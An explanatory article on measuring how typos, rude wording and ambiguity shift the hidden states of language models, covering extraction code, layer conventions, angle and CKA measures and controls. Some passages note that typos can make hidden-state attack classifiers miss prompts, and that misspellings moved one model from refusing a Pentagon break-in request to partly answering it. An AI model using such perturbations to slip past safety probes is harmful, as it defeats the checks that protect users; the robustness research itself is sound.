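# Measuring how typos, tone changes and ambiguity shift the hidden states of large language models

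## Hidden states and prompt perturbations

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities through a long calculation on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers call the intermediate vectors hidden states. In the basic experiment, researchers make a small, deliberate change to a prompt (a perturbation), run both versions through the same model, and measure how much the hidden states differ.

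*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical noise. This matters for some deployed systems that screen prompts for attacks by classifying hidden states, because the classifier can fail on a misspelled message that the model itself handles without trouble.

### From a question to the next token

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have one token each, so the question "What is the capital of the country Georgia?" becomes about nine tokens, counting the question mark. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary item. Some models also add a vector for the token's position in the sequence, while others introduce position later.

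At this stage "Georgia" has the same vector in every prompt. Context comes in through the layers, of which there are commonly 12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the vector already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one token position as

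$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. A hidden state therefore belongs to one token at one layer. Nine tokens in a 32-layer model give 288 of them, before counting the starting vectors. The running vector at each position has a name of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it.

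The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel (eight per layer in the original transformer of 2017). At position $i$, a head computes a "query" vector from the stream there, and a "key" and a "value" vector from the stream at each position up to and including $i$. It compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

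$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from one token's stream to another's. A head at "Georgia" might put most of its weight on "country" and copy over information that marks Georgia as a nation. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the prompt's final position, multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every vocabulary item, and converts the scores to probabilities. It uses these probabilities to choose the first output token. The vector at the final position is called the last-token hidden state, and researchers can record it at any layer.

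This arithmetic limits how a typo can reach the last position. Misspelling "Georgia" leaves the final token, a question mark, with the same starting vector (or nearly the same, in models that add position vectors, if the typo changes the token count). Feed-forward units take no input from other positions. A displacement in the last-token hidden state, meaning the perturbed vector minus the clean one at the same layer, therefore first arrived through attention heads drawing on the altered part of the prompt.

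### What the last position holds

Attention in these models is causal, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin show the effect with an unfinished sentence, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". The vector at "it" can't draw on either ending, so it may have aspects of both. The same would happen with "What is the capital of Georgia, the country?", where the vector for "Georgia" can't draw on the later word "country". Only the final position can draw on the whole prompt, which is a good reason to measure there.

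The last token's hidden state is probably not a full summary of the sequence, though *TokDrift* (2025), a study of how tokenization affects models that write code, treats it as one. Training pushes the model to predict the next token, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that this objective doesn't require the last vector to summarise a sentence. The PromptEOL template works around this by asking the model for the meaning of a sentence in one word, so that predicting the next token and summarising the sentence become nearly the same task. Without such a template, the last position has access to the prompt but "not faithful compression of every fact in it", as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it.

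The vector that produces the next token can also omit information needed later, because inference software normally keeps the keys and values of all past positions in memory, and each new token attends to them afresh. For example, a chat model may begin its reply with "The", as in "The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi", and the vector that produces "The" need not contain Tbilisi. Measurements on a small 8-layer model in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) are loosely consistent with this. The statistical link between the vector behind the next token and the hidden states of the prompt was strongest for recent computation and weaker, but still present, for earlier computation.

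*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different last-token hidden states, and that training does not undo this. In principle, then, the vector identifies the prompt exactly. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the difference, and a tiny difference may be useless to the next layer or to a simple classifier. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct prompts from the vectors at all positions, also treats the problem as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently. The theorem implies that any typo changes the vector, so a perturbation study that reports only that a change occurred shows little. It also needs to compare the size of the change with some reference value.

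### One question and three alterations

Here is the question again with three altered versions:

- Clean: "What is the capital of the country Georgia?"
- Typo: "What is the capital of the country Geotgia?"
- Rude: "What is the capital of the country Georgia, you useless machine?"
- Ambiguous: "What is the capital of Georgia?"

The typo leaves the request alone. David and colleagues call such a change intent-preserving: a human reader takes both versions to express the same intent. They separate this from behaviour preservation, where the model's response also stays the same, and the gap between the two is not small. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 594 pairs of responses to clean and misspelled prompts. In 94.6% of pairs the judge found that the answering model had understood the same request, but it rated only 76.6% of the pairs as substantively equivalent responses. With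 three or four small slips per message, equivalence ran from 82% to 96% depending on the model and the kind of prompt. With a typo in every second word it fell to between 50% and 76%. (The definition is about human readers and the check used none, so the 94.6% is a proxy.)

The typo does change the tokens. "Georgia" is common enough to have its own token in many vocabularies, while a tokenizer probably has to split "Geotgia" into fragments such as "Ge", "ot" and "gia". The model then starts from different vectors, and more of them. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, warn that this spoils position-by-position comparison, because the fifth token of one version may no longer correspond to the fifth token of the other.

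Typos don't always preserve intent, either. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, study typos in Korean, whose script groups letters, or jamo, into syllable blocks. One wrong key inside a block can produce a different but valid syllable, making the intended word ambiguous. They also found that deleting the spaces between words, which disrupts human readers, left accuracy close to its level on clean text, so how bad a typo looks is a poor guide to its effect on a model.

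The rude version asks for the same capital but also suggests that the user is annoyed, or at least wants to sound annoyed. It would be odd if the hidden state didn't reflect this, since an apology or a shorter answer might be a sensible response. Whether rudeness also makes answers less accurate is a separate question. Comparing the rude prompt with the clean one introduces a confound, because the insult adds three words just before the final question mark, and any three words would move the vector somewhat. A prompt with "you wonderful machine" in place of the insult would be a fairer comparison.

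Dropping "the country" is the only edit that changes what the user has asked, though it looks like the mildest. Georgia is also a US state, with Atlanta as its capital, so a good reply gives both capitals or asks which Georgia the user means. An unchanged hidden state would be a fault here, because it would mean that the model was proceeding exactly as if the user had specified the country. But a changed hidden state doesn't prove that the model has handled the ambiguity well, since the vector may simply have moved toward Atlanta.

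So less movement is not always better, and a single robustness score averaged over all three kinds of change would be hard to interpret. Even a typo should arguably move the hidden states somewhat. When David and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the capital of "Crance", it replied that the user probably meant France, and then gave Paris. It could not have pointed out the misspelling if the typo had left no trace in its hidden states.

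### Movement, readability and effect

Studies of perturbed prompts address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the hidden-state vector changes, whether the kind of perturbation can be identified from that vector, and whether the change affects the model's answer. Lee and Lee's study is useful because it treats these questions separately.

Detecting a shift requires only the clean and perturbed hidden states and a measure of distance, such as the angle between the two vectors (the rotation). The shift is commonly compared with the between-prompt baseline, the typical distance between the hidden states of unrelated prompts. Lee and Lee instead compared the gap between the average clean and average misspelled vectors at each layer with the scatter within each group. They then worked at the layer where this gap was largest relative to the scatter.

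To detect a perturbation in the hidden states, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from those states. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden-state vector by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Lee and Lee's probe reliably identified misspelled questions, even when its training data didn't include that type of typo. A probe's accuracy depends on whether the shifts have a consistent direction, so it doesn't measure how far typos move the vector. A linear probe would struggle with even large shifts if every typo moved the vector in a different direction, but it could easily detect a small shift that always went the same way. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

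Accuracy in Lee and Lee's tests fell steadily as they added typos, by up to ten percentage points for one model, but the shift in hidden states differed from the state that usually accompanies a wrong answer. Lee and Lee compared the two by drawing two directions in the space of hidden states, both starting from the average of the clean questions that the model got right. One direction ran to the average of the clean questions it got wrong, and the other, the typo direction, ran to the average of the misspelled questions. Misspelled questions lay further along the typo direction whether or not the model answered them correctly.

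That is still a correlation. To test for a causal effect, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, for instance, they replace a component's value in the perturbed run with its value from the clean run and see how far the output recovers. Chan and colleagues do this one attention head at a time.

Two examples in *Latent Undertow* suggest that the size of a rotation does not determine how much the model's response changes either. The "Crance" typo rotated the hidden state at the end of the user's message by 44.2°, and the model still answered Paris. Typos scattered through a question about breaking into the Pentagon rotated it by 45.8°, and the model went from refusing outright to refusing partially and then giving general information on the building's security. Two hand-picked prompts can't show how often this happens, but they are enough to rule out a simple rule that equal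 angles have equal effects.

Testing outputs alone takes less work, but it shows little about how a prompt change affects the hidden states. David and colleagues also misspelled a request for a phishing email. The model refused in exactly the same words as before, although the hidden state had rotated by 31.6°. Different disruptions can also have similar effects on the output. Chan and colleagues corrupted 30% of a text for GPT-2, an older open model, in several ways. Random tokens and random words changed its generated text by nearly the same amount (0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the text with random tokens was much less probable to the model, so even two output measures disagreed. A plausible answer also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. If the model answers "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Tbilisi", it may have represented both meanings of "Georgia" and selected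 one, or it may never have represented the American state. Only the hidden states offer a way to tell these two cases apart.

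## How last-token hidden states are extracted and compared

Hugging Face's free software library Transformers can return a model's hidden states along with its predictions, so recording them for a clean and a misspelled prompt takes a few lines of code. Two researchers who both report "the last-token hidden state" may still have recorded different vectors, because they read different tokens, counted the layers differently, or one took the last layer's output before rather than after a rescaling step. They may also measure the shift between the two prompts differently, and a typo can have a large effect on one measure and almost none on another.

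### The procedure

For an open chat model, the steps are:

1. Write each clean prompt and its altered version so that they differ only in the edit. Lee and Lee alter between 5% and 25% of the syllables in an exam question, always starting from the clean text, and leave the answer choices alone.
2. Put both versions through the model's chat template, which adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The edit has to come before this step, or it may damage the markers. The system message (the standing instructions before the user's turn) must be identical. Some templates insert the current date, which is a reason to run both versions on the same day.
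3. Run one forward pass on each version, meaning a single trip through all the layers with no text generated, and ask for the hidden states.
4. Find the last token that isn't padding.
5. Copy the vector at that position from every layer.

For one prompt at a time, the code for steps 2 to 5 is short:

```python
inputs = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    messages, add_generation_prompt=True,
    return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt")
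with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
last = inputs["attention_mask"][0].nonzero()[-1].item()
vectors = torch.stack([h[0, last] for h in out.hidden_states])
```

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the returned object has one entry for the embedding output and one for each layer. Each entry holds a vector for every token of every prompt in the batch. The code above keeps only the last token's vector from each entry. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that is 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers per prompt, or about half a megabyte at 32-bit precision. Storing the vectors for every token of a long prompt would take hundreds of times as much space.

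Researchers can also collect hidden states while the model writes its reply, using the library's `generate()` function, but this makes it easier to pick the wrong vector. The first generation step returns vectors for the whole prompt, and later steps normally return them only for the newest token. A reply to the forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* reports a small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba. The vector from which the model chose a token had only a moderate cosine similarity to the vector at that token once it was part of the text. A study of prompts needs the vector at the end of the prompt, before any reply exists.

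### Which token

The end of a prompt could reasonably mean any of four places. In "What is the capital of the country Geotgia?", it could be the last fragment of the final word, such as "gia", or the question mark after it. It could also be the marker that the chat template adds to close the user's turn, or the short header that opens the assistant's turn, which the template adds only if the researcher asks for it.

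Reading the hidden state at the last word is risky when the typo is in that word, because the two versions then start from different vectors at the measured position, and part of the displacement is just the difference between two rows of the embedding table. A closing marker avoids this because it is the same token in both versions. The size of the shift also depends on how far the measured token is from the typo. David and colleagues measured rotations of 43° to 56° at the misspelled token, but only 4.7° at a marker ten tokens later.

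Systems that screen prompts commonly read the hidden state at the marker that closes the user's turn. The assistant's header usually comes next and is the same every time, so the hidden state at the marker doesn't have to encode the first word of the reply. The model predicts that word from the hidden state at the header's last token. That token is arguably the better place to measure how a typo changes the answer, but someone studying a deployed classifier should use the same token the classifier does.

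Padding can also cause errors. To process several prompts at once, the library pads the shorter ones to a common length with dummy tokens. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt is a dummy token, and its vector is useless. If it's on the left, the last position is correct, but in GPT-2 the real tokens get later position numbers unless the caller supplies corrected ones. Since a typo often changes the token count, the clean and misspelled versions can get different amounts of padding, and the resulting error looks like an effect of the typo.

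Searching backwards for the first token that isn't the padding token can pick the wrong token, because many people reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding and the search then skips the real one. The attention mask avoids this by marking each real token with 1 and each padding token with 0. Running one prompt at a time also avoids it, and is slower but hard to get wrong.

### Which layer

The forum question *Last layer hidden state* notes that the library returns 13 vectors per token for GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Entry 0 is the starting vector, so entry 5 is the output of the fifth layer. A programmer who counts layers from zero would call that layer "layer 4".

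Chan and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. When they number hidden states, layer 0 is the embedding output, which they leave out because it directly reflects the changed token. When they number attention heads, layer 0 is the first layer and layer 11 is the twelfth. David and colleagues call layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B its final residual stream, which suggests that they count its 32 layers from zero. A reader who uses 31 as the index into the library's output would get the vector from one layer too early.

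The last entry has a further complication. After the final layer, the model normalizes the vector before computing scores for the next token. Many recent models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides the vector $x$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each of the $D$ coordinates by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$y_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

(In practice, a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.) The division changes only the vector's length, but the gains change its direction because they stretch some coordinates more than others. GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing.

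In the library's code for GPT-2 and Llama, only the last entry has been normalized, but this isn't true of all models. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a more recent documentation page, warns that the last entry may not match a separate output called `last_hidden_state`, because some models apply normalization or other processing to `last_hidden_state` before returning it. Researchers who want the unnormalized vector can attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output as the model runs.

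The choice can reverse a result. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed an open model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training and measured how far typos displaced its last-token hidden state. The average displacement settled down in every layer they plotted except the one they call layer 32, where it grew. They state that layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by RMSNorm. If that's right, someone who recorded only the last entry would conclude that training made the model more sensitive to typos, and someone who stopped one step earlier would not. (In the library's usual numbering, entry 32 would also include the work of one more layer, so normalization may not be the whole explanation.)

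Layers well before the last are also worth examining. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used vectors from every layer of several models as input for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialized in predicting the next token. Their tasks weren't about typos, but Lee and Lee also found the strongest trace of misspelling in the early or middle layers (layers 9 or 10 in three models, and layer 18 in the fourth).

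One forward pass returns the hidden states from every layer, so it makes sense to store them all. Reporting only the layer with the most striking result is risky, because the largest of 33 noisy numbers tends to be large by chance. Lee and Lee avoided this by using 176 questions from one Korean test to choose the layer and questions from another to evaluate their probe.

### Length and angle

Write $h$ for the clean hidden state and $h'$ for the perturbed one. The displacement is $x = h' - h$, and its length is

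$$\|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)^2}$$

The cosine similarity of the two vectors, and the rotation $\theta$ that goes with it, are

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

where $h \cdot h'$ means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses three. Suppose $h = (6, 8, 0)$ and $h' = (6, 6.4, 4.8)$. Both have length 10. Their dot product is $36 + 51.2 + 0 = 87.2$, so the cosine is $87.2 / 100 = 0.872$ and the rotation is about 29°. The displacement is $(0, -1.6, 4.8)$, which has length about 5.06.

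A probe that reads only the third coordinate registers a change from 0 to 4.8, while one that reads only the first registers none. A probe can also give both vectors the same score even when it reads the coordinates that changed. For example, adding three times the second coordinate to the third gives 24 for both vectors, because the two changes cancel. If the probe's weights form a vector of length 1, its score can't change by more than the length of the displacement, here 5.06, and it changes by that much only if the weights are parallel to the displacement. Length and angle therefore limit how much a linear probe's score can change, but the actual change depends on the direction of the displacement relative to the probe's weights.

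The length of a displacement depends on the scale of the hidden states, which can differ a lot between a model's middle and final layers. A displacement of 5 is large if hidden states have length 10 but small if they have length 500. Dividing by $\|h\|$ helps. It's also hard to tell from the displacement's length alone whether a vector turned or only grew. For example, $(9, 12, 0)$ is 5 away from $h$, almost as far as $h'$ is, but points in the same direction as $h$.

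The cosine has the opposite weakness. It ignores length, so it doesn't distinguish $(9, 12, 0)$ from $h$. David and colleagues found that single typos left the vector's length nearly unchanged, so they lost little by reporting angles. It's worth checking whether length also stays stable in each new study.

They also explain why they give degrees instead of cosines. When two vectors both have length $R$, the displacement between them has length

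$$\|x\| = 2R \sin(\theta/2)$$

which for moderate angles is almost proportional to the angle. A 30° rotation moves the vector about three times as far as a 10° rotation does. The corresponding cosines are 0.866 and 0.985, which look rather similar. Subtracting the cosine from 1, as many papers do to get a "cosine distance", produces the reverse distortion, because that quantity grows with the square of the displacement. It's about nine times as large at 30° as at 10°.

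*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares a standard model with one that builds its starting vectors from the bytes of each token, and gives both the same prompts with a single letter changed or two letters swapped in one word. The byte-based model's last hidden state moved 2.6% less in cosine distance, which is roughly 1.3% less in Euclidean distance if the vectors kept their length. The typo's drop in the probability of the originally preferred next token was 11.8% smaller, so a single percentage for "robustness" would depend heavily on the measure chosen.

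A few coordinates can also dominate an angle. If both example vectors are given a fourth coordinate with the value 100, the displacement is still 5.06 long, but the cosine rises to 0.9987 and the rotation falls from 29° to about 2.9°. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, but David and colleagues found that unrelated prompts were only 34.6° apart on average at the closing marker, so the vectors there must share a large common part. An angle therefore means little until it's compared with the angles between other prompts in the same layer.

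The gains in the final normalization can instead increase the measured rotation. If the gain is 3 for the third coordinate and 1 for the others, the rotation in the original example increases from 29° to about 59°, even though the layers computed the same values.

### Many copies of a prompt, and groups of prompts

One typo in one prompt gives one displacement, which may reflect the particular letter more than typos in general. Jain and colleagues made many perturbed copies of each prompt and used two statistics. With $S$ copies, displacements $x_1, \dots, x_S$ and their average $\bar{x}$, these are

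$$\text{mean} = \|\bar{x}\|, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{(D-1)S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{i=1}^{D} (x_{s,i} - \bar{x}_i)^2$$

The mean is the length of the average displacement, so it measures the movement that the copies have in common. The variance measures how much their movements differ. If one typo moves the vector by $(0, 0, 5)$ and another by $(0, 0, -5)$, the mean is zero even though both typos moved the vector. The average length of the individual displacements, which is 5 here, is a useful third number because opposite movements can't cancel in it.

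The two statistics are also on different scales. The mean is a length that includes all $D$ coordinates, while the variance is an average per coordinate, in squared units. With 4,096 coordinates, a variance of only 0.01 puts a typical copy about 6.4 away from the average. A small mean may also be only noise, since a hundred displacements of length 5 in random directions have an average of length about 0.5.

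The Fisher separation score, which Lee and Lee used to choose a layer, compares whole groups of clean and misspelled questions:

$$J = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{typo}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{clean}}) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{typo}})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state of a group, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, which equals the average squared distance of the group's hidden states from $\mu$.

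Two groups can be easy to separate even when their score is low. Suppose they differ by 2 units in one coordinate, and that this coordinate and 1,000 irrelevant ones all have a variance of 1 within each group. Then $J = 4/2002$, or about 0.002. But if the values follow a bell curve, a probe that uses only the useful coordinate classifies 84% of prompts correctly. Lee and Lee report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on typos that drop the last consonant of a syllable. The score at the chosen layer was 0.020, but a probe trained without that type of typo ranked a misspelled question above a clean one about 84% of the time.

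The score also doesn't use the pairing of clean and misspelled prompts. Most of the scatter in the denominator comes from differences between the questions, and subtracting each clean vector from its misspelled partner would remove it. The numerator compares only averages, so the score misses typos that shift each question's hidden state in a different direction. The score is a reasonable way to choose a layer but a poor estimate of how far a typo moves a prompt's hidden state.

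### Comparing whole sets of vectors

Two other measures compare sets of vectors instead of individual pairs. For linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, Chan and colleagues put the clean vectors of a layer into a matrix $A$, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. They put the perturbed vectors into a second matrix $\tilde{A}$ of the same shape. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

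$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|A^{\top}\tilde{A}\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F \, \|\tilde{A}^{\top}\tilde{A}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In effect, CKA asks whether tokens that were close together in the clean version are still close together in the perturbed one. The result runs from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for the same arrangement.

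Hidden states can move a long way and still count as having "the same arrangement" under CKA. If a typo shifted every hidden state by the same vector, however long, CKA would be exactly 1, because subtracting the averages removes the shift. The Fisher score would detect that shift. CKA is also unaffected by rotating the whole set or scaling it uniformly, although either change could ruin a probe trained on clean text.

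High-variance coordinates are an even bigger problem for CKA than for angles. If a layer has one coordinate with variance 100 and a hundred with variance 1, and a perturbation completely scrambles all but the first, CKA is still $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or 0.99, given enough tokens. Without the high-variance coordinate, it falls to nearly 0. Chan and colleagues therefore rank the coordinates by their variance on clean text and drop the top five from both matrices. Five is somewhat arbitrary, so results with none dropped and with twenty dropped would be useful. Large coordinates don't always matter, though. In the small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, most probe results held when the coordinates with the largest average values were dropped.

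CKA requires each row of one matrix to correspond to the same row of the other, which fails when a typo changes the token count. For example, splitting "Geotgia" into "Ge", "ot" and "gia" lengthens the question from nine tokens to eleven. Matching tokens by position then pairs "Georgia" with "Ge" and the question mark with "ot", and leaves the last two tokens unpaired. In a longer text, every token after the typo would be off by two positions. Even the single-letter typos in *Kronecker Embeddings* raised the token count by 8% on average.

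Chan and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices the same size but doesn't realign tokens shifted by a typo. They say their CKA values for typos therefore mix real changes in the hidden states with this mismatch. Replacing or shuffling whole tokens keeps the count the same, so the mismatch doesn't affect those values. When David and colleagues measured rotation at the typo itself, they used only typos that kept the misspelled word's token count. This avoids the mismatch but excludes many ordinary typos, probably including most misspellings of "Georgia". A third option is to match the unchanged words by their place in the text and leave out the misspelled one.

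Comparing only the last token avoids having to match up tokens between prompts of different lengths, since both versions end with the same marker, even if it comes two positions later in the misspelled one. CKA can also be used here, with one row per prompt instead of one per token, but it then needs many prompts. With few rows and thousands of columns, even unrelated sets of vectors can get a high score. Shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing CKA gives the score to expect from unrelated vectors.

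The two-nearest-neighbour estimate doesn't require matching at all. It measures intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points spreads out locally. Points scattered along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space with thousands of coordinates. For each point $i$, Chan and colleagues find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and from the $N$ points in a batch they compute

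$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_2^{(i)} / r_1^{(i)}\right)}$$

The formula works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. On a curve, the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first, but in ten dimensions the two are usually at nearly the same distance. If the second neighbour were always 10% farther away, the estimate would be about 10.5, and if it were always twice as far, about 1.4. The formula assumes that points are spread fairly evenly around each neighbourhood, and it fails if two points coincide, because $r_1$ is then zero.

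Chan and colleagues treat each token, rather than each prompt, as a point, so the estimate describes how the tokens of the texts spread out in a layer but not where they are. The estimate wouldn't change if a perturbation moved the whole set to another part of the space or replaced it with an unrelated set of similar complexity. It's best used alongside a measure that compares positions.

### Controls

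A displacement of 5 or a rotation of 29° needs a baseline, and the simplest is to run the clean prompt twice. A forward pass involves no random choices, so the two vectors should be identical, or very nearly. They can differ when the batch size or the amount of padding changes, because the hardware then adds numbers in a different order and rounds differently. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores each number only to within about 0.4%. If the misspelled prompts run in a different batch from the clean ones, the second copy of the clean prompt should therefore run in a different batch too. Results may also differ slightly between programs. Lee and Lee read hidden states with Hugging Face's library but produced the answers with vLLM, an inference engine whose arithmetic may not match exactly.

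Random edits of equal size test whether the edit under study has an effect beyond that of changing the text at all. Chan and colleagues used this control to study an attack that picks the most damaging replacement tokens. For each token the attack replaced, they put a random token in the same position of a control text. The attack disturbed GPT-2's hidden states more than the control did, so the number and position of the edits can't explain the difference. For keyboard slips, the equivalent control replaces the same letter with a random one instead of one from a neighbouring key.

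One wrong letter can split a word into three tokens or turn it into another common word that has a single token, so it's safer to define "equal size" by the number of tokens as well as the number of letters.

Retokenized copies address this more directly. Most text can be split into tokens in many ways, and the tokenizer picks one. Jain and colleagues feed the model a different split, such as "prob" followed by "able" for "probable", which changes the tokens but not the characters. A typo, by contrast, may change the token boundaries, the recognizable words and even the meaning at once.

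For "Geotgia", a good control would be the correct spelling split into three tokens, such as "Ge", "org" and "ia". If this split moves the last-token hidden state almost as far as the typo does, and in a similar direction, the splitting probably accounts for most of the effect. If the split moves the state much less, the wrong letter itself matters. The control is imperfect because models rarely see such splits in training, so the unusual tokenization may have its own effect on the hidden state.

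A sound comparison also needs a between-prompt baseline, measured on unrelated prompts with the same model, layer, token position and template as the main experiment. Skean and colleagues use measures that include a comparison with other prompts. One of them, InfoNCE, gives a layer a better score when the hidden states of two altered copies of the same prompt are closer together than those of copies of different prompts.

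The choice of unrelated prompts can change the conclusion. The 44.2° rotation for "What is the capital of Crance?" is larger than David and colleagues' baseline of 34.6°, which would mean that the misspelled question was farther from its clean version than unrelated prompts usually are from each other. That is hard to reconcile with the model still answering "Paris". But they measured hidden states on prompts of 100 to 300 words, and in a six-word question a single name makes up much of the content. A better baseline for this example would come from other short questions, including some that differ by only one word, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", to show how far the vector moves when a similarly small edit changes the answer.

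## Comparisons of clean and misspelled prompts

The typo in "What is the capital of Crance?" comes just before the marker where David and colleagues read the hidden state, which probably explains much of the 44.2° rotation. Most typos in longer messages come well before the end, so the same researchers also measured how quickly the effect fades with distance. Jain and colleagues compare typos with retokenization, which helps separate the effect of the letters from that of the tokens. *TokDrift* examines edits to program code that change its tokens but not what the program does.

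### From the typo to the end of the message

David and colleagues took 100 prompts from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions, and ran them through three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. To make each typo, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, keeping the word's token count the same. They tried up to four places in each prompt and read the hidden states at four depths in each model.

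The average rotation at the misspelled token ranged from 43° to 56° across models and layers. Individual typos varied considerably (standard deviations of 10° to 24°), but there was no steady trend with depth.

Changing any token should produce a large rotation at that position, because the embeddings of two tokens are often nearly at right angles. If the embeddings were nearly at right angles here too, the two versions had already moved closer together by the first layer that David and colleagues measured. They report no control, such as a correctly spelled synonym in the same place, so their results don't show how much of the 43° to 56° rotation comes from the misspelling.

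Their rule about token counts may also select unusual typos. A misspelled word that is still a single token may well be another real word, such as "car" for "cat". A large rotation would then be appropriate, since that word alone doesn't indicate that the user meant a cat. David and colleagues don't report how many of their typos formed other words.

The shift fades quickly after the typo. In Llama, about ten tokens later, it was below 15% of its size at the typo at all four depths. The deepest layers of the other two models showed the same pattern. In Qwen's middle layers, the shift rose at some points during the decline, which David and colleagues do not explain.

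They attribute the fading to dilution, meaning that a later token takes in information from many earlier positions, and the misspelled one contributes only a small part. It is also plausible that the layers partly repair the misspelled word, so that later tokens take in something close to the original. The angles alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In Llama's last measured layer, a typo ten tokens before the closing marker shifted the hidden state at the marker by 4.7°, about a seventh of the 34.6° between unrelated prompts. A missing space at the same distance shifted it by 3.4°. Edits right next to the marker had more effect. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop caused a shift of 7.9°, and replacing it with a more unusual character caused a shift of 26.4°, or 76% of the angle between unrelated prompts.

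The 43° to 56° rotations come from a token in the middle of the message, and the 34.6° baseline for unrelated prompts comes from the closing marker. David and colleagues confuse the two positions in their own discussion, where they write that ordinary typing rotates the vector at the closing marker by 43° to 56°. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, an account of the work from the security company that employs all three authors, compares the two figures and concludes that a typo moves a prompt farther than the gap between two different prompts. The measurements don't support this, because nobody measured how far apart unrelated prompts are at a token in the middle of a message. At the closing marker, where the baseline applies, the typical typo rotated the vector by far less than 34.6°. The exceptions are short messages and typos close to the end, such as "Crance".

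The effects of two typos roughly added up. When the typos were about two tokens apart, the shift after them was around 1.6 times that of a single typo. When they were 15 or 25 tokens apart, the shift matched that of a single typo until the second one, then jumped and settled at 1.8 to 2 times the single-typo level. David and colleagues also argue that the effects of mild and severe edits fade at the same relative rate. Their angle measurements fit this only loosely, since one token after the edit the full stop kept about 32% of its original rotation and the more unusual character about 44%.

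A typo may still matter even when the angle at a later position is small. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used activation patching on the hidden states at chosen positions in damaged inputs and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. They first tested a 10-layer attention-only model that they had trained on number sequences. In its first layer, repairing a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of replacing the state at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing the states at undamaged positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position.

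Garg and Beck found the same broad movement in ordinary language models of up to 32 billion parameters, using questions with replaced words or shuffled letters. The effect seems to start at the typo and spread to other positions layer by layer. Whatever remains at the last position in the last layers feeds directly into the prediction, even if the angle between the clean and misspelled hidden states is small.

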